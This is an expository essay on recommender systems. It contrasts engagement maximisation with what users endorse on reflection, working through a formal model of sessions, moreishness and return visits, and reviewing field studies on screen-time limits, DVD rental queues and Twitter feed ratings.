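# Separating what users value from what engages them: point-process models of return visits in recommender systems

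## What recommenders maximise and what users endorse

A recommender system is an algorithm that picks the few items a user will see from a very large set. Such systems choose the posts in social media feeds, the next video on YouTube and the rows of films on Netflix. Most of them rank items largely by predicted engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, likes, watch time or the length of a session (one visit to a platform, from arrival to departure). Engagement can differ from user-endorsed utility (utility for short), which is how much an item or session is worth to the user, as judged by the user on reflection. For example, a person can spend an evening watching videos and later think it was wasted, but a system that learns only from engagement will then recommend more videos like them.

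*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for separating what users value from what engages them. It infers utility from the timing of users' return visits, using a temporal point process, a probability model for when events occur. Judging this proposal requires knowing what platforms currently maximise, why they do so, and what "utility" would mean as a replacement.

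### How a recommender ranks

The first social media feeds showed the newest posts first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* explains that platforms stopped using this order because the supply of posts grows while a user's free time does not, and because accounts that want a large audience post constantly to stay at the top of the feed.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the four-stage pipeline that has usually replaced the timeline. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a rough cut using little computation; on YouTube, according to Google, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A model that needs more computation scores each remaining candidate for this user in this context, and the scores determine the order. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the list,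 for example to prevent one author from filling it.

The score is where the platform's goal enters. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, reproduces a simplified version:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P is a probability that a machine-learning model estimates, and dwell time is how long the user stays on the item. Suppose dwell time is measured in minutes and neither of two clips triggers a penalty. A stunt clip has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, with an expected dwell time of 30 seconds. Its score is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.26. A short language lesson has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 2% of a share, but an expected dwell time of only 12 seconds, so its score is 0.20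 + 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.26. The stunt clip ranks first because of its longer dwell time, although the user is twice as likely to like or share the lesson. Without dwell time, the stunt clip would score 0.26 and the lesson 0.46.

Real systems have the same basic structure. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company, now X, released the code of a newer system in January 2026. In the documentation of its May update, X (2026) describes a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that uses a user's engagement history to predict the probabilities of fifteen actions on each post, including liking, replying, dwelling, following the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and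 adds the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022), the source of Brown's sample score, states that no real platform optimises solely for engagement. Still, all fifteen of X's predictions are about what a user does while looking at the feed. The closest to a judgement by the user is a tap on "not interested", and none is about whether the user will later think the time was well spent.

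### The assumption behind engagement

Recommenders maximise engagement partly because it is convenient. Engagement signals are abundant, and models can learn to predict them with high accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. A skipped video gives the platform a free training example within seconds, whereas the user's opinion the next morning reaches it late or never. Re-ranking often serves engagement too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that platforms may add variety at this stage because a lack of it undermines engagement over the longer term.

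Convenience justifies the practice only if what people do shows what they want. Economists call this idea revealed preference. In its simplest form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, option X counts as at least as good as option Y for a person if the person chooses X from some set that also contains Y. Utility is then a numerical scale that assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Some economists treat choosing and maximising utility as synonyms, a position that Hausman (2012) rejects. A platform needs only the weaker claim that choice is good evidence of preference.

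Treating engagement as evidence of what users value leaves users in charge, since nobody at the company has to decide which videos are good for people. It also does not depend on what users say about themselves, which may be flattering. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this approach can mislead even a well-intentioned platform. In the paper's example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest might be hoping that the host will move it somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right, but the host cannot distinguish the two cases by how much the guest has eaten.

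An older, philosophical objection comes from *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), a critique of the self-interested agent of economic theory. Sen complained that under the revealed-preference definitions, anyone who chooses consistently is maximising utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. He argued that the approach presumes too little, because there are sources of information about preference and welfare other than choice, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. The second objection also applies to the weaker claim, not just the strong one. Someone who shares a fundraising post out of loyalty to a friend, or replies to a stranger's post to correct it, raises the predicted score of similar posts without having wanted them.

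Inconsistent choices do not reliably reveal the problem. A revealed-preference theorist can notice that a person picks X over Y on Monday and Y over X on Tuesday. But Sen also noted that once time has passed, an observer can hardly distinguish inconsistency from a change of taste, and that people like variety anyway. If a log shows that a user stopped at eleven one night and carried on past midnight the next, the user may have been inconsistent or may have had a change of taste.

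Brown applies Sen's argument to recommenders with an example. A user scrolls past one video and stays on another for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason. The user may have enjoyed the video and want more. Or it may only have caught their attention, and they may be indifferent between the two videos, think this one was a waste of time and the skipped one better, or think both were a waste and want something else entirely. They may also have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because their spouse had started talking.

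Brown concludes from this example that recommenders cannot infer from behavioural data what users reflectively want. The example shows only that a single watch is ambiguous, and a longer record might not be. A chance interruption should not recur with the same kind of video, for instance, and some hate-watchers will eventually press "not interested". It is harder to tell whether any pattern of behaviour also separates enjoyment from compulsion, but Agarwal and colleagues assume that one does.

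### Three readings of utility

"What the user judges on reflection" is still imprecise, because people reflect at different times and about different things. Suppose someone opens a video app in bed at eleven, planning to watch for fifteen minutes, and is still watching at half past midnight. The engagement record shows a ninety-minute session, which looks like a success.

On the planned reading, the standard is what the person decided beforehand, so they wanted fifteen of the minutes but not the other seventy-five. Economists who study self-control favour this reading, and Brown quotes a finding by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that people consume more digital media than they "would have chosen for themselves in advance".

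The second-order reading looks at the viewer's attitude to the desire itself. Brown takes it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, from second-order desires about which of those wants we would like to have. At midnight the viewer wants the next clip but may also wish not to want it. Brown calls acting on desires one reflectively endorses volitional alignment, and treats it as one dimension of authenticity. Frankfurt's standard example of its absence is the unwilling addict. Sen arrived at a similar structure from economics, which Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes as a ranking of rankings. The viewer has one ordering that puts the clip above sleep and another that reverses them, and would rather be moved by the second.

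Another way to define what users endorse is by how they judge a session once it is over. Kleinberg and colleagues have this judgement in mind when they note that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms.

These standards can disagree, although they all agree for the tired viewer who wakes up annoyed. Suppose the viewer instead spent most of the ninety minutes on a concert recording they had never heard of, and the next morning it seems the best part of the week. The viewer broke the plan but judges the evening favourably. Someone else may plan ninety minutes of clips, keep to the plan, and still wish to be a person who wanted to read instead. The later verdict can also change, since a judgement made at seven in the morning after too little sleep may soften by the weekend. Sen observed, in a footnote that credits Derek Parfit, that there is no general reason to expect people's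 future interests, as they assess them today, to match those interests as they will assess them later.

Anyone who builds or audits a recommender needs different data for each reading of "endorse". Plans show up in the time limits users set for themselves, or in what they say on arrival. A questionnaire after the session can record their verdict on it. Second-order desires are the hardest to observe, and measuring them probably requires asking people what they would like to be drawn to. A model that predicts the questionnaire answers well may still serve users' plans poorly.

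### System 1 and System 2

Models of this problem simplify a person into two decision processes. System 1 is fast, impulsive and driven by immediate satisfaction, while System 2 is slow, forward-looking and guided by long-term goals. Agarwal and colleagues give the examples of checking a phone for notifications (System 1) and watching videos to improve one's skiing (System 2). They describe items by their utility and also by their moreishness, which is an item's power to make a user continue or come back on impulse, whatever its utility.

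The names System 1 and System 2 come from psychology, but in these models they are labels, not claims about the brain. Kleinberg and colleagues chose them because they are evocative and say they do not rely on the psychological connotations. Agarwal and colleagues likewise call the scheme a simplification of specific mechanisms. One video can appeal to both systems, and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that appealing to System 1 does not always make the user worse off, so the split does not sort videos into good and bad.

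Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative choice by siding with the long-run self and treating System 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Dividing a person into two systems doesn't justify that assumption. Sen made the same point about the economist John Harsanyi, who had given each person both an ethical and a subjective ordering of preferences. As Understanding Society recounts, having two orderings does not tell anyone which to follow when they conflict. The assumption also fits some readings of utility better than others, since a forward-looking System 2 is closer to the person who made the plan at eleven o'clock than to the one who looks back on the concert.

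### Whose judgement should count

It is not clear that a user's reflective preferences should override their immediate ones. Someone planning an evening may be too strict, and the same person on the sofa at midnight may know better how much rest they need after a hard week. Philosophers have long doubted that introspection uncovers a fixed true self. Brown discusses several of them, including Adorno and Nietzsche, and accepts that people partly create their second-order desires. Psychologists have found that people form some preferences only when asked about them. In Brown's example, a lawyer starts wanting to be a painter after a colleague asks whether law was always the plan. If a conversation can create a preference, so can the wording of a survey, and a platform may therefore partly create the "reflective preference" it measures.

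People's behaviour can reveal a preference before they recognise it themselves. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept recommending to her. A system that served only her stated preferences might never have led her to consider this. But the case does not justify maximising engagement, because the recommendations mattered to House because she thought about them and accepted what they suggested.

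Philosophers sometimes define welfare by idealised preferences, those a person would have after calm deliberation with full information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what these would be, and that there is a risk of paternalism whenever someone else selects which of a person's preferences count. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also raises the possibility that users would still prefer divisive or hostile posts after thinking it over, contrary to what reformers hope.

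These are good reasons to be modest about the reflective standard, but they are weaker as a defence of engagement. A designer has to rank by something, and engagement is also a standard that somebody chose, for example by deciding that a share should count ten times as much as a like. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that engagement-driven feeds are not value-neutral and may favour particular individualistic values. They let users choose the values a feed should promote, and compared the resulting order with the engagement-based one. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.06. The two orders were therefore almost uncorrelated on average, though τ for single feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

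Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 users of X on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts in their feed of followed accounts with those in their algorithmic feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. This also weakens the idea that ranking by engagement simply gives users what they care about, though it is limited evidence about utility, since a person may be glad to have read a post that goes against their values.

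Platforms therefore have to choose a standard, but this does not prove that the reflective one is correct. Its advantage is that the user remains the judge. Defining utility as what users themselves endorse gives the platform less room for paternalism than a list of wholesome content would, and users can dispute the result if the system misjudges what they endorse.

The direct way to learn what users value is to ask them, and Brown suggests that platforms do so through surveys, a choice of feeds, or recommenders that users can talk to. Edelman proposes structured interviews to learn about values beyond revealed preference. Answers are much scarcer than clicks, however, and Brown concedes that many users see no point in the controls platforms already offer. Agarwal and colleagues instead study the decision to come back, assuming that impulse affects it briefly and utility for longer. Coming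 back is still a choice, so Sen's objection applies to it as much as to a click. The practical question is which observable data, if any, would distinguish a viewer who valued those ninety minutes from one who just could not stop.

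## Why session data cannot separate value from impulse

A platform's session data records what a user watched and how long they stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a single session to find out how much this record reveals about what users value. In the model, the platform's goal is to make users happy, and it tries to lengthen sessions only because it treats a long session as a sign of a happy user.

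### The model

A user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

- The value v is what an average item is worth to the user, as System 2 judges it, while the user is still interested.
- The span q is the probability that the user is still interested after an item. Otherwise they have had enough, and nothing they watch afterwards is worth anything to them.
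- The moreishness p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- The outside option W is what the user would gain by doing something else, such as sleeping, for the time that one item takes.

A session then has two phases. While the user is still interested, they continue whether or not an item appeals to System 1, and they gain v − W per item on average. Once they have had enough, they leave at the first item that doesn't appeal to System 1. Until then, they lose W on each further item and gain nothing from it.

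The interested phase contains at least one item. After that item, with probability q, the user is in the same position as at the start, so the expected length L satisfies L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). The unwanted phase can be empty, because the last item the user wanted may not have appealed to System 1. With probability p there is one more item and then the same situation again, so the expected length M satisfies M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Adding up the items and what each one brings or costs:

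expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. The user knows from experience what a visit is worth on average and stays away if the expected utility is negative, in which case session length and utility are both zero. Behavioural economists call such a user sophisticated because they foresee that they will lose control, even though they cannot prevent it once the session has started.

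If p is zero, the second term disappears from both formulas. A longer session then means a larger q and a better-off user, so the revealed-preference assumption holds. If p is positive, a longer session may come from either phase.

### Two users with identical sessions

Suppose v = 6 and W = 1 for two users, Ada and Ben. Ada's feed has a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 0.5. She wants 10 items on average and watches 1 more than she wants, so her sessions average 11 items and her utility is 5 × 10 − 1 = 49. Ben's feed has a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.9. He wants 2 items on average and watches 9 more, so his sessions also average 11 items, but his utility is 5 × 2 − 9 = 1.

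A platform with millions of sessions knows much more than their average length, so one might hope that the full distribution would tell Ada from Ben. It does not, as a short calculation from the model shows. The generating function of a session's length T is the expected value of z^T, a power series in which the coefficient of z^n is the probability that the session lasts exactly n items. Two distributions with the same generating function are therefore identical. For a sum of independent quantities, the generating function is the product of the separate ones. The interested phase has the generating function (1 − q)z/(1 − qz), and the unwanted phase has (1 − p)/(1 − pz). The model treats their lengths as independent, so for the whole session

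G(z) = (1 − p)(1 − q)z / [(1 − pz)(1 − qz)]

Swapping p and q leaves this expression unchanged. Ada and Ben therefore each have a 5% chance of stopping after one item, a 7% chance of stopping after two, and equal chances of stopping at every other length. With enough sessions, the platform can work out that the two numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, but it can't determine which one is the moreishness, however many sessions it observes.

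The value v does not appear in G(z). If Ada's items were worth 2 each instead of 6, her utility would drop from 49 to 9, but the distribution of her session lengths would stay the same. Even a platform that knew p could not calculate her utility. It learns about v only from the fact that she visits, which implies that v is at least 1.1. For Ben, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 5.5.

The symmetry between p and q depends on the assumption that interest ends at random, with the same probability after every item. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a variant in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. In this variant, the user stays for a set number of items and then continues until one fails to appeal to System 1. No session is shorter than the set number, and beyond it the probability of each session length is p times that of the length one item shorter, so a platform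 could estimate moreishness from the long sessions.

Session lengths do not determine utility in the variant either. Suppose p = 0.5 and W = 1. If the first item is worth 1.6 and each later item is worth 10% less than the one before, the user watches at least four items and five on average, and the utility is about 1.5. If the first item is worth 15 and each later item is worth half the one before, the distribution of session lengths is the same, but the utility is about 23.8.

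These results concern only session length. Platforms also log likes, skips and pauses, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, and some signals may carry more information about utility. But using them requires an assumption about how each one relates to what the user values, and that assumption cannot come from session lengths.

### Raising engagement until the user quits

Ranking changes the content users see, and with it p, q and v. A platform can influence these hidden quantities only indirectly, by selecting items on features it can observe, such as topic or format. Each selection produces some combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations a content manifold. Whether maximising engagement helps users depends on the shape of this set.

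On a manifold where only quality varies, so that q and v rise together and p stays at zero, engagement and utility rise together. Suppose instead that only moreishness varies. With Ben's other parameters (v = 6, q = 0.5, W = 1), the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Mean items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 12 | 0 |
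| 0.92 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

The platform has data only for the middle column. In that data, every change up to the last row looks like an improvement, but each extra item lowers Ben's utility by one unit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the engagement maximum on such a manifold always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as the user visits, the slope of expected length with respect to p is 1/(1 − p)², which is always positive. Hence no value of p that leaves the user with some utility can be the maximum, because a slightly larger p would lengthen the session and the user would still come. Utility falls continuously as p rises, so engagement peaks exactly where utility reaches zero:

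p* = (v − W) / [(v − W) + W(1 − q)]

For Ben, p* is 5/5.5, or 10/11. The model assumes that an indifferent user still visits. Beyond p*, visiting would make the user worse off, so engagement falls at once from its highest value to zero.

This is how the model explains people who quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the person who announces they are deleting their account is often one of the heaviest users. A platform that relied on session length would have had no warning, because that person's sessions were as long as ever. Ben stops because visiting is no longer worthwhile for him, even though his tastes never change. The explanation therefore does not require addiction in the full sense, in which past consumption changes how much a person needs later.

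The cliff appears for a single user with a fixed outside option. If users had different outside options, they would reach their cliffs at different times, and total engagement would decline more gradually. There may also be earlier signs of the cliff. In the variant with shrinking values, a user who expects more trouble leaving plans a shorter visit, so engagement climbs in stretches separated by sudden drops.

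More moreish content is often more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + 2p, q = 0.5 and W = 1. Utility is then 4 when p is zero and rises to a maximum of 5 at p = 0.5, where the average session has three items, one of them unwanted. A platform that maximises engagement raises p to about 0.88, where sessions average about 9.5 items and utility is zero. The user is better off with some moreishness than with none, so a rule to minimise it would also be a mistake. But engagement rises with p both below and above 0.5, so it can't show the platform where to stop.

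### Divergence without inner conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the engagement maximum and the utility maximum strictly differ, then the engagement-maximising content is more moreish than the utility-maximising content, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. The second case can occur even for a user with no System 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a tutorial video. Suppose p = 0 and W = 1. If the user learns everything from one clear video worth 10, the session has one item and a utility of 10 − 1 = 9. If the videos are confusing, worth 2 each with a span of 0.8, the user watches five on average and gets a utility of 5 × (2 − 1) = 5. The worse content produces five times the engagement, even though the user never acts against their own judgement.

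If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, neither cause has much effect, and Kleinberg and colleagues bound the loss. If moreishness is at most a and v always lies within b of some v₀, maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most 2b × (mean length at the utility maximum) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a). With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 6 and a mean length of 10, the loss is at most about 2.3, on sessions worth around 50. Engagement is a good guide for such a platform. But a and b are limits on hidden quantities, so a platform cannot tell from session lengths whether it meets these conditions.

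*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes another way engagement can mislead when users have no inner conflict. In its model, a platform repeatedly shows a user a small set of items, and the user picks the best one or an outside option. Most users prefer a popular type of content, while a minority gets much more from a niche type. The platform does not know at first who is in the minority but can learn from users' choices. When the minority is small, the policy that maximises engagement differs sharply from the one that maximises utility and can leave users much worse off.

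Engagement records whether a user picked something, not how much they liked it. In an invented example, a platform shows two items per visit. A popular item has a 60% chance of suiting any user's mood and is worth 2 when it does. A niche item has the same chance of suiting one user in twenty, the enthusiasts, and is worth 20 when it does, but it never suits anyone else. Two popular items give every user an 84% chance of finding something. Two niche items give enthusiasts the same 84%, so the platform gains no engagement by finding out who they are. Testing for enthusiasts by pairing a popular item with a niche one would reduce engagement, because the other nineteen users in twenty would have only a 60% chance of finding something. Average utility per visit is 1.68 if everyone gets popular items and 2.44 if enthusiasts get niche ones, so maximising engagement loses nearly a third of the achievable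 utility.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* proposes starting with a mixed slate of popular and niche items, then personalising once the platform has seen what users pick. In the invented example, five visits with one item of each type identify 99% of the enthusiasts. Across a hundred visits, this policy lowers engagement by about 1.4% and raises total utility by more than 40%. The paper's general result is that, as the platform gives more weight to the future, the mixed policy comes close to both the best achievable utility and the best achievable engagement. Exploration reduces engagement only slightly because users can still choose the popular item.

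Evidence from Netflix suggests that better matching raises engagement to some extent. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements moved viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, and total viewing rose. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people watch nothing when they see a hit in place of the title they would prefer, so a better match adds a play. The enthusiasts in the invented example accept the popular item as often as the one they prefer, so discovering them does not raise engagement. The experiment counted only plays, and the most niche titles, where a small minority's tastes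 matter most, barely gained.

However, a mixed slate would not separate Ada from Ben. It shows which of two items a user picks, but a user may pick the more tempting one and regret it.

### What a little extra data can do

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several sources of information from outside the session log, of which surveys are the most direct. Survey answers are too scarce to train a ranking system on alone, so they propose using surveys to find out what kind of content manifold the platform is on. A platform could check whether the changes that raised engagement also raised satisfaction, and rely less on engagement if they did not.

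The model also predicts how satisfaction should vary with session length. Utility eventually increases with length if q is larger than p, because a long session probably means that the user stayed interested, and eventually decreases if p is larger than q. A session of one item is worth 5 to either Ada or Ben, but a session of twenty is worth about 92 to Ada and about −6.5 to Ben. Ben's best sessions last four items, and sessions of fourteen or more are a net loss to him. Both users have twenty-item sessions equally often, so this difference cannot be found from the log alone, but a modest number of answers about satisfaction after long sessions could reveal it.

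A survey can also ask how long people wanted to stay. Ada would report wanting 10 of her 11 items and Ben 2 of his 11. The number of unwanted items, 1 for Ada and 9 for Ben, equals p/(1 − p), so the platform can calculate p. Researchers have measured this kind of regret in the field, but Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising it, since a person who never visits has nothing to regret. Both methods assume that people can judge their sessions accurately.

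If outside options differ across users, the number of people who visit is another clue. In an illustration from Kleinberg and colleagues, the outside option W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across users, q is 0.5, and v is 1 + 0.7p. The formulas then imply that at p = 0 everyone visits and watches 2 items on average. At p = 0.5, 80% visit and watch 3 items, and at p = 0.7 only about 38% visit and watch 4.3. A platform that averages over its visitors sees use rise steadily, while total use per registered person rises from 2 items to 2.4 and then falls to 1.6. Long sessions with a shrinking audience therefore suggest high moreishness.

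Changes to the interface can serve as experiments. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item with low value, low moreishness and high span, since it does nothing to satisfy the user's interest. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a random mixture of content behaves like a single type with the averaged parameters, so the effect of reminders is easy to calculate. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value, never appeals to System 1 and uses up none of the user's interest. Ben's sessions shrink from 11 items to about 6.5, counting the reminders, and his utility rises from 1 to 5.5. Ada's sessions lengthen slightly to 11.9 items, and her utility falls from 49 to 48. Autoplay should have the opposite effect. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably has the higher moreishness.

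This inference depends on the reminder working as the designer expects, and in one field experiment it did not. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep, shown between 1 and 5 a.m. Among users who received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The effect lasted for weeks after the clips stopped. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which learned from the responses that some of these users liked celebrity content and then showed them more of it. An analyst who expected reminders to reduce the use of moreish content would have concluded that this platform's content was not moreish, even though the campaign had changed which content users saw. A usable test would need a dull reminder and a recommender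 that does not learn from people's reactions to it.

Users can also generate informative data deliberately. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the Kleinberg model to users who try to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. System 2 decides whether to start an item, and System 1 determines how long the user stays. If a tempting item holds someone for twelve minutes and a more rewarding one for four, the user must refuse the tempting item more than two-thirds of the time before offering the other produces more engagement. Each refusal gives up whatever the tempting item was worth, so steering is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead end up following the algorithm's objective. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no direct benefit to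 the user, can greatly reduce the foresight required. The result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, but it illustrates why a decision to start an item can be more informative than the time spent on it, if impulse affects the two differently.

### All-or-nothing visits

The model already includes a decision of this kind, whether to open the app, but makes little use of it. With W fixed at 1, Ada and Ben both expect positive utility, so both visit at every opportunity, even though a visit is worth 49 to her and only 1 to him. The frequency of their visits gives no information about this difference until Ben's utility turns negative and he stops visiting. Agarwal and colleagues call this account of arrival unsatisfactory because it makes visiting a binary choice, whereas they expect people to visit more or less often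 depending on how satisfied they are.

Kleinberg and colleagues mention that how often a user returns might reveal more about utility. A small change to their model shows why. Suppose W varies from day to day, uniformly between 0 and 6, because some evenings offer better alternatives than others. Ada should visit whenever W is below about 5.5, which is on 91% of days, and Ben only when W is below about 1.1, which is on 18% of days. Their sessions still have identical lengths, but a count of visits now distinguishes them.

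That calculation assumes that System 2 decides every visit and that past sessions don't affect when the next one starts. But people also open apps on impulse, sometimes minutes after closing them. Ben might therefore return as often as Ada, and a count of visits would again fail to distinguish them. The timing of their returns could distinguish them only if impulse and utility affect it differently.

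## Evidence that people use what they do not endorse

Ben, who wants 2 items and watches 11, is hypothetical. Separating impulse from utility is worthwhile only if enough real people resemble him, and session logs cannot show whether they do. Researchers have therefore compared what people use with what they planned to use, or with what they say about it when asked. The gap seems large in some comparisons and very small in others.

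### Limits people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the most direct test of the interpretation that people's use is planned. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. The study tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, where participants averaged 153 minutes a day in total. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed to the end.

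A randomly chosen group of participants could set daily limits for each app. A limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, relative to the control group. On average they would have given up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits, which they would have no reason to do if they were content with how they expected to behave.

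A second treatment tested for habit formation, in which use today increases demand later. For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day (39%). After the payments ended, this group still used the apps less than the control group did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

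Habit makes self-control problems worse, because giving in today makes use tomorrow more likely. These results allow a rough estimate of how much worse. Using the apps for one minute a day less in one three-week period led to 19/56, or 0.34, minutes less in the next period and 12/56, or 0.21, minutes less in the one after. Of that 0.21, about 0.12 (0.34 × 0.34) comes from the lower use in the second period. The other 0.10 or so is left from the original effect, which therefore keeps about 29% of its strength from one period to the next. A permanent reduction of one minute then lowers use by a further 0.34/(1 − 0.29) = 0.48 minutes through habit. That further reduction lowers use in the same proportion, and so on, so the total reduction is 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.9 minutes.

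In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day. Multiplying by 1.9 to account for habit gives about 47 minutes, close to the 48 that Allcott and colleagues obtain from their full model and use to conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of use. About half of that share is a measured effect, and the rest is extrapolated through habit. The extrapolation does not fit the data perfectly, because the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. They suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. On the other hand, they assume that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and most of their alternative assumptions give a share larger than 31%.

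It is also debatable which of a participant's decisions to count as the plan. The limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was only 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed the limits when they reached them. Some of them were probably giving in to temptation, while others may have had a good reason to continue. When the control group predicted their future use, they underestimated it by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. People mostly know that they will use the apps more than they would like, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model. A platform that asks users on arrival how long they will stay may therefore learn what they expect to do, which can be far from what they would choose.

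The habit result also makes it harder to infer utility from return visits. Three weeks of payments changed people's behaviour for at least six more weeks, so a lasting effect on use can come from habit. Habit is not always bad for the user, since it can reflect learning or friendships the user has built up, but a habit's persistence alone does not show that the user endorses it.

### Films that people ordered first and watched last

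Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, used the rental queues of Quickflix, an Australian company that sent DVDs by post, as a record of people's plans. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. They ranked the films they wanted next in a queue, which meant choosing for some future evening, and later picked what to watch that night from the discs they had at home.

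To learn which films people feel they should watch and which they want to watch, the researchers had 145 volunteers rate films on both scales. They then used the ratings of the 500 films that Quickflix stocked to predict scores for its whole catalogue. A 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea ranked as the strongest "should" film, and a violent science-fiction horror film as the strongest "want" film.

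The data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. Milkman and colleagues studied 11,964 pairs of films in which the customer had ranked one film higher and received it first. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of pairs when the first was the more worthy film, and in 11.3% when it was the lighter one. With controls for the customer and the films' lengths, the difference was 1.3 percentage points. In the fitted model, customers also kept the wartime documentary about 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

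The effect is in the direction expected from self-control problems, but it is small. Most reversals would have happened anyway, perhaps because of a change of mood. The estimate is probably too low, since some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived. Even so, only 55% of customers with enough rentals kept worthier films longer, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The tendency weakened as customers gained experience, which Milkman and colleagues interpret as people learning about their own bias.

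Quickflix customers chose from their own queues, without an algorithm showing them the most tempting film each evening, so the study provides little evidence about how large the gap can become in a feed. It also treats the queue as the better guide to what people value, but people may like the idea of having watched a queued film more than they would enjoy watching it.

### Judging tweets one at a time

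*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter from February 2023. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in mixed order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter, which is close to the second-order reading because it concerns what a person would like to be shown.

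Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, users preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations, so the algorithm's tweet would be rated higher about 45 times in 100. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with its engagement ranking than with chronological order. For tweets as a whole, the ranking therefore increased time spent while only slightly improving the selection, as judged by users.

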